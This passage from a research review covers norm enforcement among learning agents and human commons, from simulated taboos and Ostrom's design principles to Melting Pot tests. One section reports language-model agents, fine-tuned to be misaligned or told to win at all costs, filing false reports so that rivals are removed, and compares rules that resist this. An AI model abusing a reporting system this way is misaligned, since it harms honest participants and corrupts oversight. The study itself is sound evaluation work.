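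An agent loses 20 points when it fires the beam, and the target loses 35. When an agent eats a forbidden berry, the others see it change colour. Any agent that then hits it receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, nearly the value of four berries. The colour mark disappears after the hit. Köster and colleagues compared three conditions: no forbidden berries, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a taboo on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

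Agents never learned to avoid the poison without a taboo. When there was one, they first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and only then began to avoid the forbidden berries. This order makes sense, because a taboo is worth obeying only when others enforce it reliably.

Adding the pointless taboo helped. At first, agents with two taboos ate more forbidden berries and were punished more than agents with one, because they had more rules to break. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries and spent less time poisoned. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, the group's total reward was clearly higher with two taboos in the third and fourth (p = 0.0005 and p = 0.003). This advantage was gone by the end, perhaps because enforcing a useless rule itself reduces reward.

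The second taboo also made punishment more accurate. Some populations with one taboo went back to hitting unmarked agents after learning not to, but none with two taboos did.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), the later journal version, attributes the benefit of a pointless taboo to a difference between enforcing and obeying. Catching an offender takes much the same skill whatever the offence, so practice on one taboo carries over to another, whereas an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden colour separately. The pointless taboo gives agents more offenders to practise on, and the better enforcement then makes the useful taboo easier to learn.

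The benefit tended to be greater with more agents, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison took effect, but none of these trends was steady. Among groups of six to ten agents, for example, it peaked at eight.

An earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019), which Köster and colleagues describe, suggests another use for pointless rules. People rarely see anyone break an important rule, so they may not know whether the group would still enforce it. Extra rules that impose little burden give them more chances to find out. In the simulation, groups with such rules held together better when members became less confident that rules would be enforced.

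None of this solves the second-order problem, because agents were rewarded for punishing offenders from the start. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied both the rules and the reward. The game also has no commons. Berries are plentiful, and an agent that eats poison harms only itself, so the useful taboo protects each agent from its own mistake. A catch limit, by contrast, requires a crew to give up fish for the benefit of others, and the crew would still want to break it even after learning exactly how fish breed.

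### Reporting overfishing in a simulated lake

In the poison game, agents needed a large reward to punish. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the punisher loses nothing and removes a rival. Its agents run on language models, so they can read a written rule and report anyone they believe has broken it.

One of their three simulations is a fishery with 4 to 20 agents and up to 3,000 fish. After a short round for talking, each agent takes between 0 and 100 fish per round. If $P$ fish remain after the harvest, the next round starts with

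$$P + 0.3P\left(1 - \frac{P}{3000}\right)$$

The fishery closes for good if fewer than 100 remain. By this formula, the lake can supply at most 225 fish per round indefinitely, which is 56 each for 4 agents but only 11 each for 20. If everyone took the maximum, 4 agents would exhaust the lake at the thirteenth harvest and 20 agents at the second.

The agents' instructions include five norms adapted from the Code of Conduct for Responsible Fisheries, which the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published in 1995:

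- fish in ways that keep stocks healthy in the long term;
- err on the side of conservation when the effects are unclear;
- protect habitats and wildlife;
- handle fish with care;
- report catches and damage honestly.

None of the norms sets a catch limit, so agents have to judge for themselves how much is too much. The norms on habitats and handling mostly don't apply in a game where agents fish by choosing a number.

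Half the agents in each group were well behaved. The other half were either models that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, or models instructed to compete aggressively. Under the simplest rule, a single report removed the reported agent from the game.

In the other two simulations, where agents competed to advertise products or answer users' questions, the fine-tuned bad agents used this rule against their competitors. They filed many false reports, though nothing in their training concerned reporting, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones.

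In the fishery, however, the same fine-tuned agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because an aggressive harvester threatens everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent gains most by reporting the real offender. Agents instructed to win at all costs did not distinguish offenders from innocent participants, and their false reports removed most participants within three rounds.

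Ye and Steinhardt then tried four stricter rules. In the first, a small language model checks each report before anyone is removed. The second also removes the reporter if the check fails. The other two give each agent a reputation, which determines how much its reports count:

$$\rho = \frac{2 + v}{3 + v + F}$$

$v$ is the number of an agent's reports that passed the check. In the plain version, $F$ is the number that failed. In the escalating version, each failure adds more to $F$ than the last, for instance 3 for the first and 6 for the second. An agent's reputation starts at 0.67. After two false reports and no valid ones, it falls to 0.40 in the plain version and 0.17 in the escalating one. The system checks a target only when the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 0.67, so a habitual liar acting alone soon can't trigger a check.

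The table shows how well each rule picked out violators in the fishery. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than removing agents at random.

| Rule | Fine-tuned bad agents | Told to win at all costs | Given hints to abuse reports | Told to abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Check reports first | 3.76 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| Also remove false reporters | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.00 | 2.45 |
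| Plain reputation | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.56 |
| Escalating reputation | 4.47 | 1.91 | 1.77 | 2.23 |

Escalating reputation ranked first or second in every column, and in 11 of the 12 settings across all three simulations. Removing false reporters worked best against agents set on abusing the system, but it again penalizes honest agents, who lose everything if they make a sincere mistake. Among the fine-tuned agents in the question-answering simulation, removal scored 0.72, which is worse than chance.

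These scores measure who gets removed, not whether the fish survive. Removing any agent, guilty or innocent, leaves more fish for the rest, just as time-outs left more apples in the commons game. The norms also came from Ye and Steinhardt, who wrote them into the instructions, rather than from the agents, and a separate model decided whether a report was valid.

### People who could talk, punish or both

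Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, tested punishment among people in a game where tokens regrew locally, as apples do in the apple commons. Groups of five moved around a grid collecting tokens worth 2 cents each. A group that harvested as fast as possible would collect a few more than the 210 tokens on the grid at the start, while a well-managed group could collect about 665 in a four-minute period.

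The 165 participants, in 33 groups, played six periods. In three consecutive periods they could exchange text messages beforehand, or pay one token to take two from someone else, or do both. In the other three they could do neither. The periods with these options came first for some groups and last for others.

Groups that began without communication or punishment stripped the grid in about 90 seconds, and did so faster in the second and third periods. Communication raised the harvest by about 92 tokens per period from a baseline of around 298. Punishment alone changed it by about 4, well within the noise. When punishment became available after three periods without it, the harvest fell.

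Participants punished one another even though it cost them money. Without communication, they did so on average about three times per period, usually because someone was moving too fast or had too many tokens. But the people they punished went on harvesting like everyone else. Janssen and colleagues suggest that the penalty was ambiguous, since it could have been for taking too much, harvesting in the wrong place or moving too quickly. About 13 per cent of those punished retaliated, and fear of retaliation was an important reason people gave for not punishing.

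When participants could talk, they typically agreed to leave the tokens alone for a set time and then harvest. They used the same penalty less often, mainly against people who broke this agreement, which everyone now knew. Those they punished then harvested more slowly.

*Punish and Voice* (2013) reports a similar result from a laboratory public goods game. The study compared punishment, messages and the two combined, and found that punishment raised cooperation when it also signalled a norm.

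Groups that had been able to talk in the first three periods still collected about 121 more tokens per period after the messages stopped. Earlier access to punishment reduced the later harvest by about 32 tokens per period. Among groups that had both options, the harvest later fell in those that had used punishment and held up in those that had not. Punishing may have damaged the agreement, or the groups that resorted to it may have had weaker agreements to begin with.

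These results differ from those in Harvest, where one envious agent restored the apples without communicating. Part of the reason may be that a fine in Harvest takes 50 points from the target for each point spent, while a fine in the laboratory took 2 tokens for each token spent. The simulated agents also had thousands of episodes to learn what provoked a fine, while the participants had at most three four-minute periods.

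Communication may also reduce the losses that punishers incur. In a model of human evolution, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) let individuals signal that they are willing to punish, and then act only if enough others signal too. The total losses from punishing a free-rider fall as more people take part. Individuals who are willing to punish can survive while they are rare, because they then lose only what it takes to signal. Participants in the token game could have used their messages this way, but agents in the simulations cannot use the beam to ask who else would join in.

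### Where the motive comes from

Experiments with learning agents show that sanctions can turn a loose pattern of behaviour into an enforced one. They provide much weaker evidence that scarcity, repeated contact or any other environmental condition leads self-interested agents to enforce a rule.

| Experiment | What makes punishing worthwhile | What counts as an offence |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Relief from envy | Earning more than the punisher |
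| Vinitsky and colleagues | A bonus for agreeing with the group | Whatever the group already punishes more than usual |
| Köster and colleagues | 35 points for hitting a marked agent | Eating a berry the researchers chose |
| Ye and Steinhardt | One rival fewer, at no cost | Breaking a written norm |

In the first three studies, the researchers added a reward that the resource did not provide. The comparison agents in the berry and pollution games, which lacked this reward, did worse even though they had the same beam, colours and need to cooperate, so the motive did not come from their surroundings.

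Vinitsky and colleagues never told their agents which colour to plant or whom to punish. They suspect that the first pattern the classifiers picked up was a simple one, such as hitting an agent that might compete for a nearby berry. Local competition may provide the first punishments, which the added motive then turns into a rule. If so, even if conditions such as scarcity can't make a group acquire a norm, they could affect which norm it acquires.

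In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, agents with no particular regard for norms reported the real offenders, apparently because overfishing hurt them too. So when agents lose nothing by reporting, sharing a stock can lead them to direct sanctions at the right targets. But these agents already understood what a fishery and a violation were, and the design gave them a way to report without loss.

One defence of the added motives is that people have them too. Participants in Janssen and colleagues' experiment paid to punish without any bonus from the experimenters. People may also learn how to punish from those around them, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents do. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that rules for enforcing norms vary widely between societies, and investigates whether people learn them by watching others punish. An agent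 with a built-in urge to punish may therefore be a reasonable model of a person, but it does not explain where the urge came from. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility of letting inequity aversion evolve in their agents instead of building it in. If it spread in a depletable commons but not in a plentiful one, that would be evidence that the environment had produced the motive.

A quicker test would be to train agents with the bonus until a norm forms, then remove the bonus and let them keep learning. This would show whether the norm still depends on the designers' bonus, in which case the agents would stop punishing, or whether the environment can sustain a norm that it could not start.

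## Field studies of communities that share a resource

Some communities have enforced limits on a shared resource for centuries, with no experimenter rewarding them for punishing offenders. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems to find out what the lasting ones had in common. Such communities differ in scarcity, locality, shared history and size all at once. Field studies can show how these conditions occur together, but as Kopelman and colleagues note, researchers usually can't control interacting influences in the field as they can in a laboratory.

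### How Ostrom chose her cases

By the late 1980s, Ostrom and her colleagues had a bibliography of nearly 5,000 case studies. Anthropologists, historians, foresters and others had written them, mostly without citing work outside their own discipline. She kept cases that were based on long fieldwork and that described the resource, its users, their rules and the outcome. Each case concerned a renewable but scarce resource within one country, shared by 50 to 15,000 people who relied on it heavily for their income.

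She compared this to the way biologists pick an organism in which a process is easy to see, and said that her cases were not a random sample. People whose livelihood depends on a resource have a strong motive to organise, so her cases probably overstate how often users try to do so. But when such people failed, it was not because they had too little to gain.

### A pasture that lasted and a fishery that did not

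Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has regulated its summer pasture through a formal association since 1483. Under a rule from 1517, no citizen may send more cows to the pasture than he can feed over the winter. The winter hay comes from private meadows, so a family can't enlarge its herd just because there is grass on the mountain. Buying land in the village does not by itself give an outsider grazing rights.

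A local official fines anyone who sends too many cows and keeps half the money. This gives the official a reason to punish, much as the agents in Köster and colleagues' study earned points for hitting a marked offender. Here, though, the villagers set up the payment themselves. Offenders are also easy to catch because the village already has to count the cows when they go up, to determine each family's share of the summer's cheese.

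Ostrom classed the village of Mawelle in southern Sri Lanka as a failure, based on fieldwork by Paul Alexander. Fishers there catch anchovies with half-mile nets that they haul onto a beach with room for only two nets at a time. They take turns in a fixed sequence, so every net gets a chance at the best site at dawn. Alexander saw no dispute over the sequence in two years, although the village had three murders and seventeen serious assaults in that time.

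The turn-taking survived, but the fishers could not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets one share brought in 1/160 of the catch. Two sons who inherited a single share would get 1/320 each. If one of them instead joined in building a new net, each would get 1/168, almost twice as much, and every existing share would bring in about 5 per cent less.

A 1933 law froze the number of nets. Mawelle had registered 32, but some fishers persuaded national officials not to enforce the law. A new road and an ice factory then opened the market for fresh fish, and prices rose fourfold. By 1971 the village had 100 nets, though 20 to 30 would have been enough, and the average net went into the water seven times that year. A net cost about three times a household's annual income and lasted about five years.

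The fishers of Mawelle had a working convention for taking turns, but it did not help them because it did not limit how many could join the queue. They wasted their profits on surplus nets rather than depleting the fish. The Turkish port of Bodrum, which Ostrom also counts as a failure, had a similar problem. Its total catch stayed roughly the same while the catch per unit of fishing effort fell sharply.

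### Eight design principles

The lasting communities did not share any specific set of rules. Ostrom argued that what they shared was eight more general features, which she called design principles:

1. Boundaries: it is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends.
2. Fit: limits on harvesting suit local conditions and match what users have to contribute in work, materials or money.
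3. Collective choice: most of the users can take part in changing the rules.
4. Monitoring: those who check the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions: penalties depend on how serious the offence is and on its context.
6. Conflict resolution: users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
7. Recognition: the government does not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
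8. Nesting: in larger systems, small groups run their own part within larger organisations.

The fines in these communities were rarely more than a small fraction of what an offender could gain. In the Harvest game, by contrast, a fine is worth 50 apples. Drawing on the political scientist Margaret Levi's work on why people pay taxes, Ostrom argues that most people comply willingly as long as they believe that others do too. A small fine is then enough, because it reassures everyone else that offenders get caught. A simple learning agent has no such beliefs, so a penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by breaking the rule.

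Ostrom rated fourteen cases or groups of similar cases. The six lasting ones had every principle that applied to them, and none of the failures had more than three. The result for the lasting ones is close to circular, because she had derived the principles from most of them.

Ostrom's comparisons within California are more informative, and they suggest that courts and legal rights were not enough to limit pumping. Three groundwater basins near Los Angeles were overpumped when their users had only two of the principles, a way to resolve conflicts and the legal right to organise. The users later added the others, and the arrangements had lasted 30 to 40 years when she wrote. Users in the Mojave area also had courts and legal rights, and they elected a water agency. But the agency treated fifteen different basins as one, large and small pumpers never agreed on who had which rights, and nobody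 limited the pumping.

A third group of cases falls in between. In the Turkish fishery of Alanya, about 100 fishers draw lots each September for named fishing spots. They move one spot east each day until January, then one spot west each day. Anyone who fishes a good spot out of turn meets the boat whose turn it is, so monitoring takes no extra effort. The agents in Danassis and colleagues' study took turns similarly but could not see who had cheated. Ostrom still rated Alanya as fragile because nothing in the system limits the number of boats, and newcomers could harm it as surplus nets harmed Mawelle.

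A resource can have clear boundaries without being private property. In a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009), Ostrom separated ownership into five rights: to enter, to harvest, to manage, to exclude others and to sell. Her colleague Edella Schlager had found that inshore fishers with the first three rights could organise themselves, and that the right to exclude outsiders helped them further. The right to sell was not essential, and many lasting communities never had it.

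### Testing the principles on other cases

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) scored 91 later studies on how well they supported the principles, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive). The average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from nine purely theoretical studies, which averaged 2.33.

They also coded 77 individual cases as successes or failures and recorded which principles each one met. They split three of the principles in two. The counts below differ from row to row because many case descriptions did not mention every principle.

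| Principle | Successes that met it | Failures that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| Rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Someone monitors | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
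| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Conflict resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government recognition | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Nesting | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Three features most clearly separate successes from failures: a defined group of users, benefits in proportion to contributions, and monitors who answer to the users. Merely having monitors is a weaker sign of success, since more than a third of the failures had them. Cox and colleagues describe two Nepalese forests with guards. Villagers hired and supervised the guards in the first, while local authorities paid those in the second, where people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

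Government recognition and nesting distinguish the successes from the failures least, because most of the failures had them too. For nesting, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.065). Recognition may still be necessary, though not sufficient. Ostrom describes how Nepal nationalised its village forests to protect them. Villagers who had looked after the forests felt they had lost control of them and began to strip them. The government reversed the policy in 1978, with encouraging results. This is better evidence for recognition than a comparison between unrelated places, because the forests and the villagers were the same before and after.

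Critics mainly object that the principles are too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel use overlapping zones and negotiate access as they go, and a strict boundary would prevent them from following the rain. Critics also argue that formal sanctions are unnecessary where social ties are strong, as in a district of Zimbabwe where people preferred to spend time reaching consensus over water. The existence of a rule can also be misleading, because the rule may not be enforced. Three villages in the Indian state of Maharashtra all had graduated penalties for misusing the forest, but only the one that applied them strictly managed its forest well.

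The table probably exaggerates the contrast between success and failure. Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers chose to report, and researchers are likely to look for good rules when explaining a success and missing ones when explaining a failure. Gaps in the data also forced Cox and colleagues to analyse each principle separately. Villages with clear boundaries may also tend to have accountable monitors, and the counts cannot separate the effects of the two.

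### What predicted success in 130 fisheries

Gutiérrez, Hilborn and Defeo (2011), in *Leadership, social capital and incentives promote successful fisheries*, studied 130 fisheries that users and governments manage together. They scored each fishery on eight outcomes, including the abundance of fish, the price of the catch and the influence of the community. According to a University of Washington summary of the work, 40 per cent of the fisheries did well on at least six outcomes, 25 per cent on four or five, 18 per cent on two or three, and 17 per cent on one or none.

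Strong leadership was the best predictor of success, followed by catch quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion, and protected areas. Leaders needed the trust of other fishers, and those who mainly served their own interests were ineffective, according to Resilience's *In novel approach to fisheries, fishermen manage the catch*. Support from local authorities was among the least important features, consistent with the weak result for recognition in the review by Cox and colleagues.

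Enforcement mechanisms and the life history of the fished species also mattered less. The low rank of enforcement is surprising, given the strong results for monitoring in other studies. One possible reason is that nearly all well-documented fisheries of this kind have some enforcement, in which case it can't explain why some do better than others. Members of cohesive groups with trusted leaders may also break the rules less often.

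The fishery for loco, a Chilean sea snail, did especially well. Until the late 1980s anyone could collect the snails, and harvesters took too many. In 1988 fishers, scientists and the government reserved 4 kilometres of shore for the fishers of one cove, who made simple rules and enforced them strictly. Other coves copied the arrangement, and two decades later it covered more than 700 areas and 20,000 fishers. Each area had about 30 fishers on average, so the system, like the Alpine communities that split, grew by adding groups rather than enlarging them.

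### The kind of resource

In *A General Framework for Analyzing Sustainability of Social-Ecological Systems*, published in the journal *Science* in 2009, Ostrom turned from rules to the conditions under which users are likely to create any. Four of them describe the resource:

- Size: users are most likely to organise around a territory of moderate size. A very large one is hard to mark out and watch, and a very small one yields too little to be worth the trouble.
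- Scarcity: users have to notice some scarcity before they see a need for rules, but they see no point in rules once the resource is exhausted.
- Predictability: users must be able to estimate what a rule would achieve. This is generally easier with a forest than with a water supply.
- Mobility: trees stay where they are, so users can count and guard them. Wild animals or water in an unregulated river are much harder to manage.

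Under the second condition, as in the simulated fishery, users are most likely to manage the resource when it is moderately scarce. When it is very scarce, Ostrom's users give up because they see too little left to save, whereas the simulated agents fail because they never learned how the resource recovers.

Mobility corresponds to locality in the simulations. Experimenters have studied predictability less, though it should matter greatly to an agent that learns by trial and error. If the growth of a lake's fish stock varies widely from year to year, an agent needs many more seasons to learn that a smaller catch now leads to a larger one later.

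The low importance of a species' life history in the 130 fisheries may still be consistent with the point about mobility, because every fishery in that sample had already organised. Mobile fish could make joint management hard to set up but make little difference once it is in place.

The effects of repetition and group size are harder to assess. Ostrom's lasting communities all had stable populations and no deep divisions in wealth or ethnicity. People expected their grandchildren to farm the same land, so in the terms used earlier, they had high discount factors. Because all the successes share these features, comparing them cannot show how much each one contributed. The apple harvesters of Willis and colleagues failed with only five agents, far fewer than Törbel's 600 people, but they lacked the villagers' rules, officials and fines.

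### Whether monitoring causes success

Even a strong association between monitoring and a healthy resource doesn't show which came first. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community forests in India, in which forests with guards were in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that villagers tended to hire guards because the forest was already in trouble, so the association alone doesn't show that guards were harmful. In an earlier Indian study, forests did better the more months of the year a guard was on duty.

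In *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a forest. They used an experimental game to measure how many members of each group were conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do, and a survey to find out who spent time monitoring. They compared both measures with the state of each group's forest.

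Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully, and these members kept others cooperating in large part by monitoring them. The finding links behavior in a game lasting minutes to the management of forests that take decades to grow. It also fits the idea of willing compliance that Ostrom took from Levi, since people who cooperate only if others do have a reason to check whether others are cooperating. But the researchers could not assign people's dispositions at random, and part of the association could run the other way, because living in a group that manages its forest well may teach members to trust one another.

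Randomised trials of monitoring avoid this problem. *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, from the research network EGAP, reports on coordinated trials that Slough, Rubenson and colleagues published in 2021. The trials took place in Brazil, Costa Rica, Peru, Uganda, Liberia and China, according to the University of Michigan. The researchers introduced monitoring by community members in 400 randomly chosen communities. The effects were modest, but these communities used less of the resource than those without the programme, knew more about its management and were more satisfied with how it was managed.

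*Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* reports that few of the 80 communities that researchers chose for monitoring in the state of Ceará took it up. Uptake was less likely where leaders or residents found it hard to coordinate, or where they faced physical barriers. Low uptake also makes monitoring look less effective than it is. If a quarter of the chosen communities monitor and reduce their groundwater use by 8 per cent, the average reduction across all of them is only 2 per cent.

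The trials are the best evidence that any of the design principles has an effect of its own. But they test only monitoring, and that monitoring began with outside help, whereas in Ostrom's cases it was part of a system that the users had built. No one has randomly assigned boundaries, graduated fines or the right to make rules to hundreds of communities, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could do so for some of these.

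Results are also hard to compare across the studies because "success" means different things in them. The Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* judges institutions by whether they make a resource more sustainable and whether people follow the rules across generations. Cox and colleagues used a single verdict on long-term management, Gutiérrez and colleagues used eight outcomes, and the trials measured use and satisfaction over a much shorter period. Mawelle would succeed if judged by compliance with its turn-taking rules but fail if judged by profit. Simulations have the same problem, since a walled map can score well on total harvest and badly on equality.

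### The principles in simulated commons

Researchers have built some of the design principles into the environments of learning agents, usually without setting out to test them.

| Principle | Closest counterpart among learning agents | Main difference from the field |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | Rooms with guarded entrances in Commons Harvest | The experimenters build the walls and fix the number of agents |
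| Fit | Proportional allocation in the network game | The researchers choose the allocation rule |
| Collective choice | Almost none | Agents cannot change limits or penalties |
| Monitoring | Public records of sanctions in the work of Vinitsky and colleagues | Watching takes no effort and the records contain no errors |
| Graduated sanctions | A freeze for one hit and lost points for a second soon after, also in Vinitsky and colleagues | Most games have a single fixed penalty |
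| Conflict resolution | Checks on reports in Ye and Steinhardt's fishery | The researchers supply the judge |
| Recognition | None | No outside authority can overrule the agents |
| Nesting | None | Groups do not belong to larger organisations |

Boundaries, monitoring and sanctions have clear counterparts in the simulations because they are easy to express as walls, observations and penalties. But the simulations leave out the work of defending boundaries and monitoring use, which field studies suggest is important. A wall stops every intruder without anybody defending it, and a record that everyone receives automatically needs no monitor who could be lazy or corrupt. The simulations therefore have no equivalent of the difference between monitors who answer to the users and those who don't, which clearly separated successes from failures in the field.

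The principles without a counterpart mostly concern how a group makes and keeps its rules. In her chapter in Ingram and Hong's collection, Ostrom describes three dilemmas. The first is restraint. The second is drawing up rules, since everyone benefits from good rules whether or not they helped to write them. The third is getting people to follow the rules. In most simulations, the researchers have solved the second dilemma in advance by fixing what agents can do and how large each penalty is. The agents of Vinitsky and colleagues went a little further by settling among themselves which colour of berry to enforce, but they could not lower the 10-point penalty or decide to give newcomers a warning first.

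An experimenter could easily let agents vote between episodes on a catch limit or the size of a fine, and make the result binding until the next vote. The experimenter could then imitate what happened in Nepal by cancelling the agents' rule partway through training, imposing a uniform one, and later letting the agents vote again.

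## Transfer to new partners and new environments

Villagers at Törbel limited the number of cows in 1517, and the rule outlived them because later villagers learned it and kept enforcing it. Simulated agents usually train with the same few partners on the same map. They may have learned a norm, or only a habit that works with those partners, and their training scores don't show which. To find out, an experimenter has to change the partners or the map.

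### Four kinds of transfer

An experimenter can test whether agents have learned a norm or only a habit by changing their partners. Suppose four crews each land 25 tonnes of fish a year and a stranger arrives who lands 60. Crews that hold back only from habit will keep landing 25 tonnes while the stock falls, whereas crews with a norm will cut the stranger's nets. A stranger who also lands 25 tonnes would be a weaker test, because the crews would carry on as before in either case.

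Transfer can also be tested by changing the resource. In the plus-shaped patch of five positions described earlier, an agent that always leaves one apple gets about 40 new apples in 1,000 steps under the original regrowth rule, and an agent that always leaves three gets about 100. Under the slower rule of the Melting Pot benchmark, they would get about 4 and 50. Both agents show restraint, but the first one's habit produces almost no apples after the change. This tests whether agents adjust to the resource more than whether they have a norm, since a group can strictly enforce a catch limit that no longer suits its fishery.

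Transfer to a different game is harder. An agent that has learned to spare the last apple in a patch has learned nothing about cleaning a river. It could carry over only a more general tendency, such as avoiding whatever the others punish. Doing so would be good evidence that it had learned how norms work and not just one behaviour.

Finally, the experimenter can replace simulated partners with people, who have their own expectations and change their behaviour within a single game. An agent that does well with people does not depend on the quirks of its simulated partners, but it may still not have acquired a norm, because people might tolerate its behaviour or work around it.

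### The Melting Pot protocol

Most of the evidence on unfamiliar partners comes from Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced it, and Agapiou and colleagues later expanded it to more than 50 games and 250 tests. Each test, or scenario, combines a substrate, which is the physical world, including the map and the regrowth rule, with a background population of bots that the researchers trained in advance.

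Developers may train their agents on the substrate by any method and for any length of time, but the agents never meet the bots before the test. These agents, called the focal population, can't learn by reinforcement during the test, although an agent with a memory can still react to what it sees within an episode.

A resident test, in which focal agents outnumber the bots, checks whether the focal agents' social conventions persist when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In a visitor test, the focal agents are the minority and may have to recognize and follow existing conventions.

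The score is the average return of the $m$ focal agents, where $F$ is the set of focal agents and $R_i$ is agent $i$'s total reward:

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

The researchers then rescale the score so that the worst agent they tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained directly on the test with the bots present.

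The researchers produce particular kinds of strangers by rewarding or penalising bots for specific events in training. For example, a bot that loses points whenever it fires the beam learns not to fire it. The test does not include these extra rewards and penalties.

### Strangers in Commons Harvest

Agapiou and colleagues wrote two scenarios for the open map, where any agent can reach any patch. In both, five focal agents share the apples with two bots that harvest unsustainably. The bots are pacifists in one scenario and "zappers" in the other. Zappers fire readily and are good at dodging because they trained alongside other aggressive bots. The recommended solution in both scenarios is to harvest sustainably and tag the bots when they get too close to a patch.

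The pacifist scenario resembles the test with the stranger's boat. If focal agents hold back but never tag anyone, the visitors will take many of the apples they spare. Agents that tag the visitors can protect those apples, and the visitors won't tag them back.

A good score would not prove that the agents have a norm, however, because agents that tag anyone near their apples could score just as well. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would need to record whether focal agents tag the pacifists more often than they tag restrained neighbours in the same position. The bots also do not learn during the test, so tagging can remove them, or drive them off if they already avoid the beam, but it can't teach them a rule.

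On the closed map, where one agent can guard a room, two focal agents start inside and must keep pacifists out. The resident version is slightly harder because three other focal agents start outside and probably fire too. In two other scenarios, the bots are zappers that harvest sustainably if they take control of a room, so a focal agent that loses its room may find the apples in good condition if it fights its way back in.

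The partnership map tests trust. In one scenario, one focal agent joins six good partners, the bots described earlier that guard one entrance and harvest only their own half of the room. The focal agent should do well if it guards the other entrance and harvests sustainably. In a second scenario, the bots also harvest sustainably but fire much more often. In a third, two focal agents must keep out five greedy pacifists. These two may already know each other, in which case they don't need to trust a stranger.

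### Baseline scores

Agapiou and colleagues trained each of their baseline agents three times on every game, for a billion steps. Across the benchmark, "prosocial" agents, which learned from the group's average reward, did worse on average than selfish ones. The commons was partly an exception, since prosocial agents did best on its open and partnership maps.

Leibo and colleagues report raw scores for the earlier versions of the scenarios, which had sixteen players and no pacifists. The table shows the average number of apples per focal agent for V-MPO, an on-policy learning method, and for agents that act at random. The zappers harvested unsustainably on the open and partnership maps, but mostly sustainably on the closed map if they held a room.

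| Map | Strangers among the 16 players | Selfish agents | Prosocial agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | None | 16.3 | 65.7 | 30.0 |
| Open | 2 zappers | 16.2 | 24.5 | 10.1 |
| Open | 6 zappers | 15.9 | 13.4 | 2.3 |
| Closed | None | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.3 |
| Closed | 2 zappers | 96.8 | 26.0 | 0.2 |
| Closed | 6 zappers | 91.4 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Closed | 12 zappers | 81.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
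| Partnership | None | 21.1 | 45.3 | 0.2 |
| Partnership | 4 good partners | 24.6 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| Partnership | 8 good partners | 28.3 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| Partnership | 12 good partners | 35.1 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Partnership | 2 zappers | 24.8 | 49.5 | 0.3 |
| Partnership | 6 zappers | 38.7 | 52.1 | 0.1 |
| Partnership | 12 zappers | 102.4 | 52.6 | 0.1 |

Prosocial agents had learned restraint on the open map, but it served them poorly against strangers. Two zappers cut their harvest to 37 per cent of its former level, and cut that of random agents, which have no strategy, to 34 per cent. The prosocial agents therefore seem to have done little to protect the apples they spared. With six zappers, they did worse than selfish agents. Leibo and colleagues attribute similar drops in other games to prosocial agents learning only to cooperate during training, which leaves them open to exploitation by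 defectors.

Selfish agents scored about 16 regardless of who joined them, but only because they had already learned to strip the map of resources. Agents acting at random earned nearly twice as much when playing with each other, much like the untrained agents in the original commons game. A stable score with new partners therefore does not show that agents have learned a robust norm.

The closed map gives almost the opposite result. Four selfish agents among twelve zappers kept 82 per cent of their usual harvest. Holding a room is evidently a skill that carries over to new opponents, since it doesn't depend on anyone else's goodwill. Prosocial agents did poorly, perhaps because an agent that gains as much from a neighbour's apple as from its own has little reason to learn to guard a room. (These selfish agents did far better than the PPO agents that Guo and colleagues trained on a closed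 map, relative to the prosocial agents in each study, so the learning method or the design of the map probably matters.)

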